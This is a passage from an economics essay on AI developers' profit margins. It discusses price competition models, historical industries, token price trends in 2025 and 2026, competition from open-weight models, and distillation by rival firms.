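Similar training costs do little to bring prices down, because firms have already spent that money when they set their prices. Similar serving costs matter more, because a developer with better chips could undercut its rivals and still make money. Serving costs can differ widely, as the GB200's sevenfold cost advantage over the H100 shows.

Narayanan and Kapur may be right that the chip shortage will end, but that alone would not produce Bertrand's outcome, which also requires enough spare capacity for one seller to serve a large part of its rivals' customers. Developers who fear bankruptcy have a strong reason not to build that much, though they may do so by mistake if they all overestimate demand.

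Amodei thinks the industry will look more like cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and software from a provider's data centers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted three or perhaps four leading AI companies, about the same number as in cloud. He said an entrant would need perhaps $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its arrival would lower the margins it hoped to earn. He thinks the likely result is a Cournot equilibrium, with margins that are "not astronomical" but also not zero. He expects AI margins to hold up at least as well as cloud margins because AI models differ in style and even in the kinds of coding they do well, while cloud services are nearly interchangeable.

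Amodei's prediction of positive margins is what the theory implies for an industry with few sellers that must commit to capacity early. He also has an interest in making it, since Anthropic's fundraising depends on investors believing something like it. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that the three leading companies were losing money. Amodei replied that their gross margins were already positive and that the losses came from training much larger models each year, which could not go on forever.

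Patel also objected that a developer would lose its margin soon after it stopped improving its models. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) adds that developers therefore have to put every dollar they earn into the next training run. It compares them with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI needed a rescue by 1980, a year after its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize. If AI developers' margins are that short-lived, Amodei's leveling-off would shrink margins along with training bills, so it would not necessarily make developers more profitable.

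### Phone directories and business software

Earlier goods with high development costs offer a test of these theories. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian describe a case very close to Bertrand's model in their 1998 book *Information Rules*. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a CD-ROM of the New York directory. Competitors such as ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance then entered with their own listings. Collecting the numbers was cheap because workers in China would retype printed phone books for $3.50 a day. The new discs started at about $200, and competition forced the price down to marginal cost.

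Nynex could keep its database private, as a developer can keep its model's weights private, but that didn't help once rivals had built an equally good one, because buyers didn't care who had compiled the numbers.

Cheap copying can't explain why phone directories lost their high gross margins, because business software is just as cheap to copy and has kept its own. The difference was the cost of switching. A directory buyer only had to put a different disc in the drive. Varian cites a study of large business systems, such as those made by SAP, in which the total cost of installation was eleven times the price of the software. The rest went on things like new infrastructure, consultants and retraining. A rival that gave its software away would have saved a new customer only about 9% of the bill. Sun Microsystems offered its office software for free when it competed with Microsoft Office, because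 it thought only a price that low would win customers.

High margins on existing customers can make a software company look more profitable than it is. Varian points out that sellers compete fiercely for customers they expect to keep, just as printer makers sell printers cheaply and earn their money on ink. Some of the later margin pays for the earlier discounts. Software products stayed useful for many years, which gave companies time to recover the cost of writing them, but an AI developer may have only months before a better model appears.

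### Fiber and airlines

High entry costs were not enough to protect the margins of the companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. According to Narayanan and Kapur, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. This is what Kreps and Scheinkman's model predicts when firms overbuild. Cable is expensive to lay but costs very little to use, so owners with idle cable will accept almost any price.

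Bankruptcies did not solve the problem quickly, because the cables outlasted the companies. Mihir Kshirsagar describes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* how surviving firms such as Level 3 bought failed competitors' assets. Much of that fiber is still in use.

Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, thinks AI chips are different from fiber because they last only one to three years. He expected that if the market crashed in 2027, two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless. That looks too pessimistic, since H100s still rented for well above their owners' costs four years after launch, although the chip shortage helped keep rents high. A glut of AI chips would probably end much sooner than the glut of fiber did, but it could still last long enough to ruin a developer that had committed to renting chips for several years.

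Airlines are a milder case. Planes and crews are expensive, but passengers can easily compare fares, and an airline loses little by selling an otherwise empty seat at a low price. Airlines' thin net margins have often failed to cover the cost of capital, according to Narayanan and Kapur. Still, a positive net margin means fares cover the planes as well as the fuel, so prices have not fallen to marginal cost. Airlines look more like the three developers in the $50 billion market, which recover their fixed costs and keep almost nothing more.

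### Was it competition or regulation?

Narayanan and Kapur also count railroads and electricity among the industries that failed to keep much of the value they created. Kshirsagar instead attributes their low returns to regulation. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage, which gave them considerable market power. But the law required railroads to serve all customers at reasonable rates, based on weight and distance and not on what a farmer's crop was worth. It also kept them from expanding into their customers' businesses. State commissions limited electric utilities' rates to cost plus a reasonable return.

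The dates support only part of this objection. Railroad capital in the United States earned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860. Many companies then failed as capacity caught up with demand, and the industry consolidated after the financial panic of 1873. Regulation can't have caused those early failures, because Congress didn't pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and Kshirsagar himself says that its limits took nearly two decades to become effective. Regulation is a better explanation for the twentieth century, when few owners were left. Brookings notes that railroad executives had used discriminatory policies to limit access to their tracks until regulation opened them up. They could hardly have done this in a fully competitive market.

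Electricity is even less useful as evidence about competition, because regulators have supported utilities' profits as well as limiting them, so utilities have not had to fear price wars. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how a guaranteed rate of profit gave American utilities the confidence to build power plants ahead of demand in the 1950s and 1960s. According to American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, the government still sets utilities' prices, and their profits depend on how much capital they invest.

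No regulator sets the price of AI work, so Kshirsagar thinks the large cloud companies behind the leading developers could keep much more of the value than railroads or utilities did. His objection rules out railroads and utilities as precedents for thin AI margins, but it applies less to phone directories, fiber and airlines. Fiber prices crashed because of overbuilding, and the United States deregulated its airlines in the 1970s and 1980s.

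### Why cloud computing and TSMC kept their margins

Amodei attributes cloud computing's profits to the cost and difficulty of entering the market, but Narayanan and Kapur attribute them to switching costs, such as fees for moving data out, contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend, and services that work only on one company's cloud. The history of fiber and airlines supports the switching-cost explanation, because both industries required a lot of capital and neither kept good margins. Cloud providers had both high entry costs and high switching costs, so their success can't show that AI developers would do equally well with high entry costs alone.

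The chipmaker TSMC has a near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips. Customers who want them have almost nowhere else to go, so TSMC did not need to make switching difficult.

The companies that kept their margins all had customers who would turn down a cheaper offer, either because the rival's product wasn't good enough or because switching would cost more than it saved. Buyers of phone directories, bandwidth and most airline seats had neither reason to refuse. High development costs and cheap copying were common to the companies that kept their margins and those that didn't. Carefully limiting capacity could also protect margins, but only while every large competitor kept to the limits.

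AI developers sell to customers who need a frontier model and to customers who need only last year's quality. The first group has three or four sellers to choose from. With an elasticity of 1.1, the Cournot formula gives a price of 1.3 to 1.4 times cost for this group, or more if the models differ in ways that matter to the buyer. The second group has many more sellers. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 past GPT-4's original level, and with that many equal sellers the same formula gives a price just 6% above cost. Developers are trying to build switching costs that would keep both groups from leaving. Without them, a developer's margin depends on how much of its customers' work still needs a frontier model.

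## What the prices of AI models show

Anyone can look up what AI models cost, so prices are the most public evidence on how hard developers compete. But people use "the price of AI" to mean three different things:

- the *price of a fixed capability*: the least a buyer can pay for a model as good as, say, the original GPT-4
- the *list price of the newest model*: what a developer asks for its latest product
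- the *average price paid*: customers' total spending on tokens divided by the number of tokens they use

Suppose last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens and everyone used it. This year an equally good model costs $1, a better one costs $10, and customers buy half their tokens from each. The price of last year's capability has fallen by 90%, the list price of the best model has not changed, and the average price paid has fallen by 45%, to $5.50.

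### A fixed capability gets cheaper very fast

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. Its researchers took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, tracked the price of matching each score, and fitted a trend. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions for 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted trend for that score was a 40-fold fall in price per year, and the trends for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

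The fastest annual rates of price decline are extrapolated from short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. That is about a 60-fold drop, and at the same pace the price would fall many hundredfold in a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. Benchmarks also overstate how well cheap models can replace expensive ones, because a small model can match GPT-4 on an exam and still be worse at a customer's work.

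*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger part of the market. It combines the prices of several hundred models on OpenRouter from July 2023 to December 2025 with records of business use from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and compares models using an index of eight benchmarks. The price of a model in GPT-4's class fell about a thousandfold in two years.

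Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version based on OpenRouter alone in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes passages from it that compare the fall in AI model prices with earlier price falls. Long-distance calls took 15 years to get 90% cheaper after the United States deregulated telecommunications, and computing has become roughly a hundred times cheaper per decade.

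Capabilities kept getting cheaper in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Max Woolf (2026) writes that he found the two models comparable in his own use. If he is right, the price of Astra's level of capability fell by 80% in 26 days. Because this relies on one user's judgment of one pair of models, it is an example of a quick fall, not a new estimate of the yearly rate.

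### Customers spent the savings on better models

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed in 2025. It stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to customers moving to more capable models as prices fell. The median token in January came from a model that scored 0.30 on the benchmark index, and by the end of the year the median score was 0.44.

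List prices of closed models were also stable. In a typical week, models that changed their price accounted for 0.9% of use among closed models and 10.5% among open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and their successors often started at the same price, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Markups can rise even when prices are stable, because a developer that finds cheaper ways to serve a model keeps the whole saving until it lowers the price.

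Most customers did not buy the best model available. In December 2025 the top score on the index was above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Customers also paid more for some jobs than others, averaging $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and $0.17 for translation. A developer's lead in quality is therefore worth much more to some buyers than to others.

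Demirer and colleagues found that inference providers charged very different prices for the same open-weight model, whereas Bertrand's model of price competition predicts a single price for identical goods. Faster services tended to charge more, which accounts for some of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that many buyers value things like reliability, or don't shop around.

### The price war of 2026

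Early in 2026, average prices fell among some buyers and rose among others. YipitData, a market research firm, found that the average price on OpenRouter fell by about 15% from the start of the year to the end of March, as developers there looked for the cheapest model that met their needs. Other businesses were buying more expensive models. An index from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, peaked in late February or March, and a broader index from the data firm Silicon Data kept rising until late May.

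The most expensive new model was Anthropic's Fable 5, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Its input price was twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Woolf dates its release to June, but Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, dates it to March. Adoption was mediocre, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* concluded that Fable 5 had shown the upper limit of what businesses would pay.

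Prices then fell quickly. The table gives the main list prices from Woolf's timeline, in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
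| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

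OpenAI made the largest price cut on 30 July, when it lowered the price of Luna by 80%. A chart published with the cut shows that OpenAI needed it because DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro would have offered better value than Luna at the old price. On 10 August Anthropic made permanent the low introductory price of Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models on 22 September.

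Both companies kept the prices of their most expensive models at $10 for input and $50 for output. Buyers could still pay less, because Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, was in Woolf's judgment better than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

The last column matters more than it seems to. An agent reads the whole conversation again at every step, and the seller stores (or *caches*) the text it has already processed, so that reading it again is cheap. Suppose that of every million tokens an agent uses, 970,000 are cached input, 20,000 are new input and 10,000 are output. The average price of a million tokens from Opus 5 is then

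0.97 × $0.50 + 0.02 × $5 + 0.01 × $25 = $0.84

For Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives an average price of $0.47. The average has fallen by 43%, although the prices of new input and output fell by only 20%. With the same mix of tokens, moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 saves 44%, all of it from cached input, which used to cost $1. Woolf estimates that saving at 70–75%, but he assumes that cached input makes up nearly all of the bill, and in this example it makes up only 58%.

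### What the two indices measure

Caching is the main reason customers can pay less than $1 per million tokens for models with list prices of $5 and $25. Analysts track what customers actually pay with indices that weight each model's price by its usage.

| | Ramp | Silicon Data |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Businesses on Ramp's platform | Users of routing services and inference networks |
| Models | OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 200 open and 120 closed models |
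| Peak in 2026 | $1.22, late February | $2.07, late May |
| Late October | About $0.63 | Just under $1 |

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) gives the peaks and the October falls of 48% and 54%. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* had put the peak at $1.15 in March, so the exact size of the fall depends on the version of the data.

Both averages can fall when no seller has changed a price. In April, according to Ramp, businesses paid an effective $1.42 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. A business that moved half its tokens from GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have lowered its average price by 28%. Some businesses made a similar shift over the summer by making cheaper models the default for their staff. Frontier models' share of tokens in Ramp's data fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. Silicon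 Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK) also changes when models enter or leave the basket, or when customers use a different mix of input and output tokens.

Silicon Data's index falls when customers switch to open-weight models, but Ramp's excludes those models. The 48% fall in Ramp's index must therefore come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's price cuts, customers choosing those companies' cheaper models, and caching. So the two leading developers were charging far less per token.

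Prices were still falling in November. Silicon Data's index dropped from $0.79 on 14 November to $0.65 on 21 November, less than a third of its May peak. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price was 39% lower than in October, while total spending was 8% higher.

Spending figures vary more than price figures do. Ramp's customers spent about the same in August and September, and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that their spending then rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak. EconoTimes reports 40% growth for the same month. The two samples clearly differ, and neither covers the whole market, but both suggest that spending was growing much more slowly than use.

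### How much of the fall is lower cost?

Price equals marginal cost times markup, so a price can fall because either one falls. If cost halves and the markup falls by a fifth, the new price is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the old one. A customer who sees this 60% price cut can't tell how much of it came from the lower cost and how much from the lower markup.

EconoTimes' November figures show how much this matters. Suppose that in October a group of sellers sold 100 trillion tokens at $1 per million, and that each million cost 40 cents to serve. Their revenue was $100 million and their gross profit was $60 million. In November they sold 79% more tokens at a price 39% lower, so their revenue rose to $109 million. The table shows their November gross profit under four assumptions about cost.

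| Change in cost per token | Cost per million tokens | Markup | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | 1.5 | $38 million |
| −31% | $0.275 | 2.2 | $60 million |
| −39% | $0.244 | 2.5 | $66 million |
| −60% | $0.16 | 3.8 | $81 million |

With the same prices and sales, gross profit could have fallen or risen by more than a third, depending on how much it cost to serve tokens. It would have held steady if the average cost per token fell by 31%. The average could fall that much even within a month, because customers were using more cached tokens and small models, which cost less to serve.

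Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, was more pessimistic at the end of November. He noted that token prices had fallen while chip rents had risen, and concluded that the industry's costs exceeded its prices by a growing amount. But the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip processes in an hour. If rent rises by 50% and new software or a more efficient model triples the number of tokens, the cost per token halves. Developers with older chip contracts may not be paying the higher rents. His comparison would show that margins had shrunk only if tokens per chip-hour had stayed about the same.

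Most of the thousandfold fall in price over several years must come from lower running costs. Even if GPT-4 had launched at ten times its running cost, eliminating the markup would have cut its price only tenfold. Smaller models, better chips and better software would still have to account for the remaining hundredfold. Shrinking markups can account for a much larger share of a price cut made over a few months.

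Luna is the clearest case of a shrinking markup. OpenAI cut its price by 80% 34 days after announcing it. If the cost of serving Luna had not changed, either it launched at five times that cost or more, or OpenAI was now selling it at a loss. OpenAI may have found some savings in those weeks, but savings of 80% are hard to believe.

Anthropic attributed Opus 5.5's price to lower costs, saying the model needs less compute than Opus 5. This explanation is plausible, although a company would rather give it than admit to pressure from a rival. A chip shortage normally discourages price cuts, but if a new model can produce more tokens on the same chips, the seller has more tokens to offer and may need a lower price to sell them all.

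In early September, businesses on Ramp's platform paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, and the ratio had been close to two to one all year. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking. The gap suggests that many buyers don't see the two companies as interchangeable. But it may also mean that Anthropic's customers choose larger models, which cost more to run, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's markup is twice as high.

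### The price of a finished task

Token prices are only one part of what a finished task costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives a formula:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

Suppose an old model costs $2 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. It needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $4. A new model costs $1 per million tokens, but it uses 5 million tokens per attempt because it reasons for longer and checks its work. It succeeds 80% of the time and needs 1.25 attempts on average, so a finished task costs $6.25. The price per token has halved, but the cost of a finished task has risen by 56%. A customer might still prefer the new model, since each failed attempt also wastes somebody's time.

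Woolf cites figures from Vercel, which runs a service that passes customers' requests to different models. By October, the average cost of a token there had dropped to 43% of its April level, but total spending had risen. Woolf's explanation is that models were improving faster than they were getting cheaper. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show whether customers were paying more for each task or having more tasks done.

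Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would like large customers to pay only for completed work. The developer would then keep any savings from using fewer tokens, at least until a rival offered to do the same work for less. Token prices would be a poor measure of what customers pay for AI labor.

### Do lower prices bring in more money?

Optimists about AI revenue often cite the *Jevons paradox*, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. A price cut raises developers' total revenue if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

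Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand from daily data on OpenRouter. They compared inference providers that sold the same open-weight model on the same day, because more expensive models are usually better and comparing different models would mix the effects of price and quality. A provider whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens.

That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the elasticity is above 1. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, and some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper providers.

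The bigger limitation is that a customer who switches providers counts as new demand for the second provider, although total sales have not risen. The whole market's response to a price cut must therefore be weaker. Demirer and colleagues conclude that an industry-wide price cut would probably reduce total spending in the short run. They leave open the possibility that demand would respond more over several years, as firms find new uses for cheap AI.

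The figures for late 2026 don't measure elasticity, though they look more encouraging for developers. November's 79% rise in tokens and 39% fall in price would imply an elasticity of about 1.2. Some of that growth would have happened at October's prices, since use had been rising for years, and some of the fall in price came from customers choosing cheaper models.

The earlier Cournot examples used an elasticity of 1.1, which is close to this estimate, but Cournot's formula uses the elasticity of the whole market, which is probably lower. A lower elasticity implies higher prices, yet OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs in the summer and autumn of 2026. Some of the cuts passed on lower costs. The cut to Luna's price looks more like the undercutting in Bertrand's model, at least for work that a small model can do.

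## Rival copies: open-weight models and distillation

Competing inference providers that run the same open-weight model are selling copies of it, which are the closest possible substitutes. Their market is therefore the nearest thing to an experiment on the second premise, that rivals sell close substitutes.

### Many sellers of the same weights

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports growth from 78 to 131 over the following year. Its starting figure may be lower than 90 because Demirer and colleagues included providers that had since left. Most newcomers served open-weight models, and some models had more than 20 providers.

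Most open-weight models attract little competition among providers. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 137 had a single provider, 32 had two, and only 14 had ten or more.

Providers can charge very different prices for the same weights. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average and would be zero if every provider charged the same. For some open-weight models it reached 1.7. A single expensive provider can produce a figure that high. If nine providers charged 30 cents and one charged $4, the coefficient would be about 1.7. Uniform prices in this market are a sign that one company controls them. Closed models sold through several clouds had almost no spread, because developers' contracts with the clouds typically fix the price.

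Providers of the same weights also sell different services. About 14% produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest provider of the same model, and 14% took more than five times as long to start answering as the quickest. Some have outages. A provider can save money by limiting customers to shorter texts or by storing the weights less precisely, so a cheap offer may come with a slightly worse model.

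Customers respond to price far less than in Bertrand's model. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 1.1 between providers of the same model. If that were the whole response, each provider could profitably charge eleven times its cost, like the single seller in the Cournot table. A markup that large is hard to believe in a market with so many entrants. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes, and customers probably respond more over several months. Customers also respond to speed, and a provider that took 10% longer to start answering sold about 1.3% fewer tokens.

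Prices also change often. Between 22 August and 19 November 2026, OpenRouter's listed prices for 421 paid models changed 732 times, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), and 709 of those changes were to open-weight models. The median change was 21%, and about four in ten returned a model to an earlier price. This instability fits Kreps and Scheinkman's model with moderate spare capacity, but some changes may have appeared only because OpenRouter switched to listing a different provider's price.

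Few providers publish their costs, so it's unclear from the range of prices how close the lowest are to the cost of running the model. Any margin a provider earns through newer chips or better software comes from running the model efficiently, and the developer gets none of it unless its license requires a fee.

### Cheap models that few customers chose

In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models cost 87–90% less than closed models with the same score on the benchmark index. They write in their introduction that the open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens stayed below 30% throughout 2025, but their weekly figures show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August. It then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model for programming.

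Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found the same puzzle in OpenRouter's data. Closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open-weight models. Yet closed models scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks, and the best open-weight models caught up within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open-weight models. They simulated moving customers off a closed model whenever some open-weight model scored higher and cost less, and the average price fell by more than 70%. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so they scaled its figures up and estimated savings of about $24.8 billion for 2025. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

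That sum is a rough measure of the revenue closed developers earn that price and benchmark scores cannot explain. It probably overstates what they stood to lose, because the simulation holds prices fixed, whereas a developer losing customers could keep some of them by cutting prices. Large companies that buy directly from a developer may also have better reasons for their choice than the small software firms that make up much of OpenRouter's business.

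### The shift of 2026

Open-weight models took over much of the use on these platforms during 2026, but much less of the spending.

| Platform and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, average in Nagle and Yue's data | 20% | under 5% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over a quarter |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
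| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |

Vercel published the June figures in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and the April and July figures in its next report. Kitson (2026) put open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway at 56% in August, in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

OpenRouter's November shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Some of that gap arises because the models are used for different work, and rereading cached text, as some agents mostly do, costs less per token with any model. But list prices show a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a twelfth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had comparable benchmark results.

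Rival copies limited closed developers' growth on OpenRouter by taking market share, but closed developers' sales there still rose. Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had taken every dollar in January, their sales would still have grown about sixfold.

All of these shares are unreliable. Nathan Lambert, who tracks the use of open-weight models, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Routing services attract customers who want to compare models, and their data omit most of what businesses buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single model can also shift the totals. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the second-ranked model, even though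 its use had fallen by 28% since the week before.

### Why customers still pay more

Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons for staying with closed models, including switching costs, brand loyalty, trust and aversion to foreign models, but they could not separate the effects of each. The events of 2026 help somewhat to distinguish them.

Habit cannot explain much on these platforms, because changing models takes little effort. The open-weight share on Vercel rose from 11% to 56% in four months. Habit may matter more for companies that have built their own systems around one developer's products.

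Benchmarks miss differences in quality that customers notice. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one-for-one and barely reduced use of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anthropic's customers evidently did not regard other developers' models as close substitutes, although brand loyalty could also explain the pattern.

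Long tasks also separate the models more than short questions do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% and the best open-weight model scores 67.9%, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. If a failed attempt wasted only tokens, the better model would be worth 23% more per attempt, far too little to justify a tenfold price difference. But if each failure also costs $50 of an engineer's time, the better model's roughly 15 fewer failures per hundred tasks save nearly $8 a task, which may be more than the entire token bill.

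This reasoning fits what customers did in 2026, when they moved bulk work to cheap models but kept paying for closed ones, presumably where mistakes were expensive. OpenRouter attributes the shift to open-weight models becoming good enough for agents. Falling prices also encouraged the shift, so its timing doesn't show how much was due to better quality.

The effects of trust and law are harder to assess. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A customer can keep its data out of China by using them through an American provider, but it may still worry about hidden flaws in the model, copyright claims or a future ban. Large companies probably worry most about these risks. If so, open-weight models have a smaller share of the whole market than they do on OpenRouter or Vercel.

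### What distillation copies

Open weights let a rival sell a copy of a model that somebody gave away. Distillation lets a rival copy some of the abilities of a model whose owner has kept the weights private. It works in four steps:

1. The follower trains a base model of its own, or downloads one.
2. It sends the leader's model a large number of questions and tasks and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
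4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that are left.

The answers from a leading developer's model are cheap compared with the research behind them. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total, would cost $125,000 at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 5. The developer may have spent billions of dollars learning how to build a model that gives such answers.

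Distillation copies a model's behavior on the tasks in the sample. Much of that behavior comes from *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The follower doesn't get the leader's weights, the reasoning that the leader hides from users, or abilities that the sample didn't cover. It also doesn't get the chips needed to serve customers or the research team that will build the next model. A follower can't start distilling until the leader's model is available, so one that relies on distillation alone will always be behind.

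Copies that arrive months after the original may still make the leader's investment unprofitable. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns its developer $1 billion a month in gross profit until cheap copies of the same quality appear. With a nine-month lead, the developer earns $9 billion, which more than covers the training cost. If distillation cuts the lead to three months, it earns only $3 billion, leaving a $2 billion loss. In practice the income would fall gradually because some customers would stay, but a shorter lead leaves less time to recover the cost.

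Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open-weight models have already reached the frontier and that training large models no longer protects a developer from competition. One of his reasons is that post-training and longer reasoning now account for much of a model's ability, so a developer can compete without the largest training run. If he is right about post-training, leading developers are more exposed to distillation, because distillation is best at copying the abilities a model gains in post-training.

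Grogan's main evidence on cost is weaker. He compares DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million with forecasts of $5–10 billion for frontier models. The DeepSeek figure covers the chip time for the base model's final training run but leaves out earlier experiments, data and staff. The true gap was probably much smaller than the thousandfold difference he describes.

### The accusation of September 2026

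On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

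The US and Chinese sides disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Each side has an interest in its account, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one gives the developers more credit.

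Distillation can help explain why Chinese models are good, but it does little to explain their low prices, because copying an expensive model's answers does not make the copy cheap to run. DeepSeek kept V3's running cost down with a design called *mixture of experts*, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) for each token. DeepSeek published the design, and competition among inference providers passes such savings on to customers. Even if American developers blocked distillation completely, they would still face cheap rivals, though perhaps weaker ones.

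### A lead of three to seven months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The difference may arise because Chinese developers distill more freely, or because more of China's best developers release their weights.

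The lag is longer in some kinds of work, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Nagle and Yue's range for 2025 was three to six months, so open-weight models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have not clearly narrowed the gap.

Customers who are content with last quarter's quality won't pay extra for a three-month lead, so a developer must earn most of its income from customers who keep upgrading or who stay for reasons other than quality.

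### What releasing weights earns

Even a model a few months behind the frontier is expensive to train, so cheap rival copies will keep appearing only if someone has a reason to fund them.

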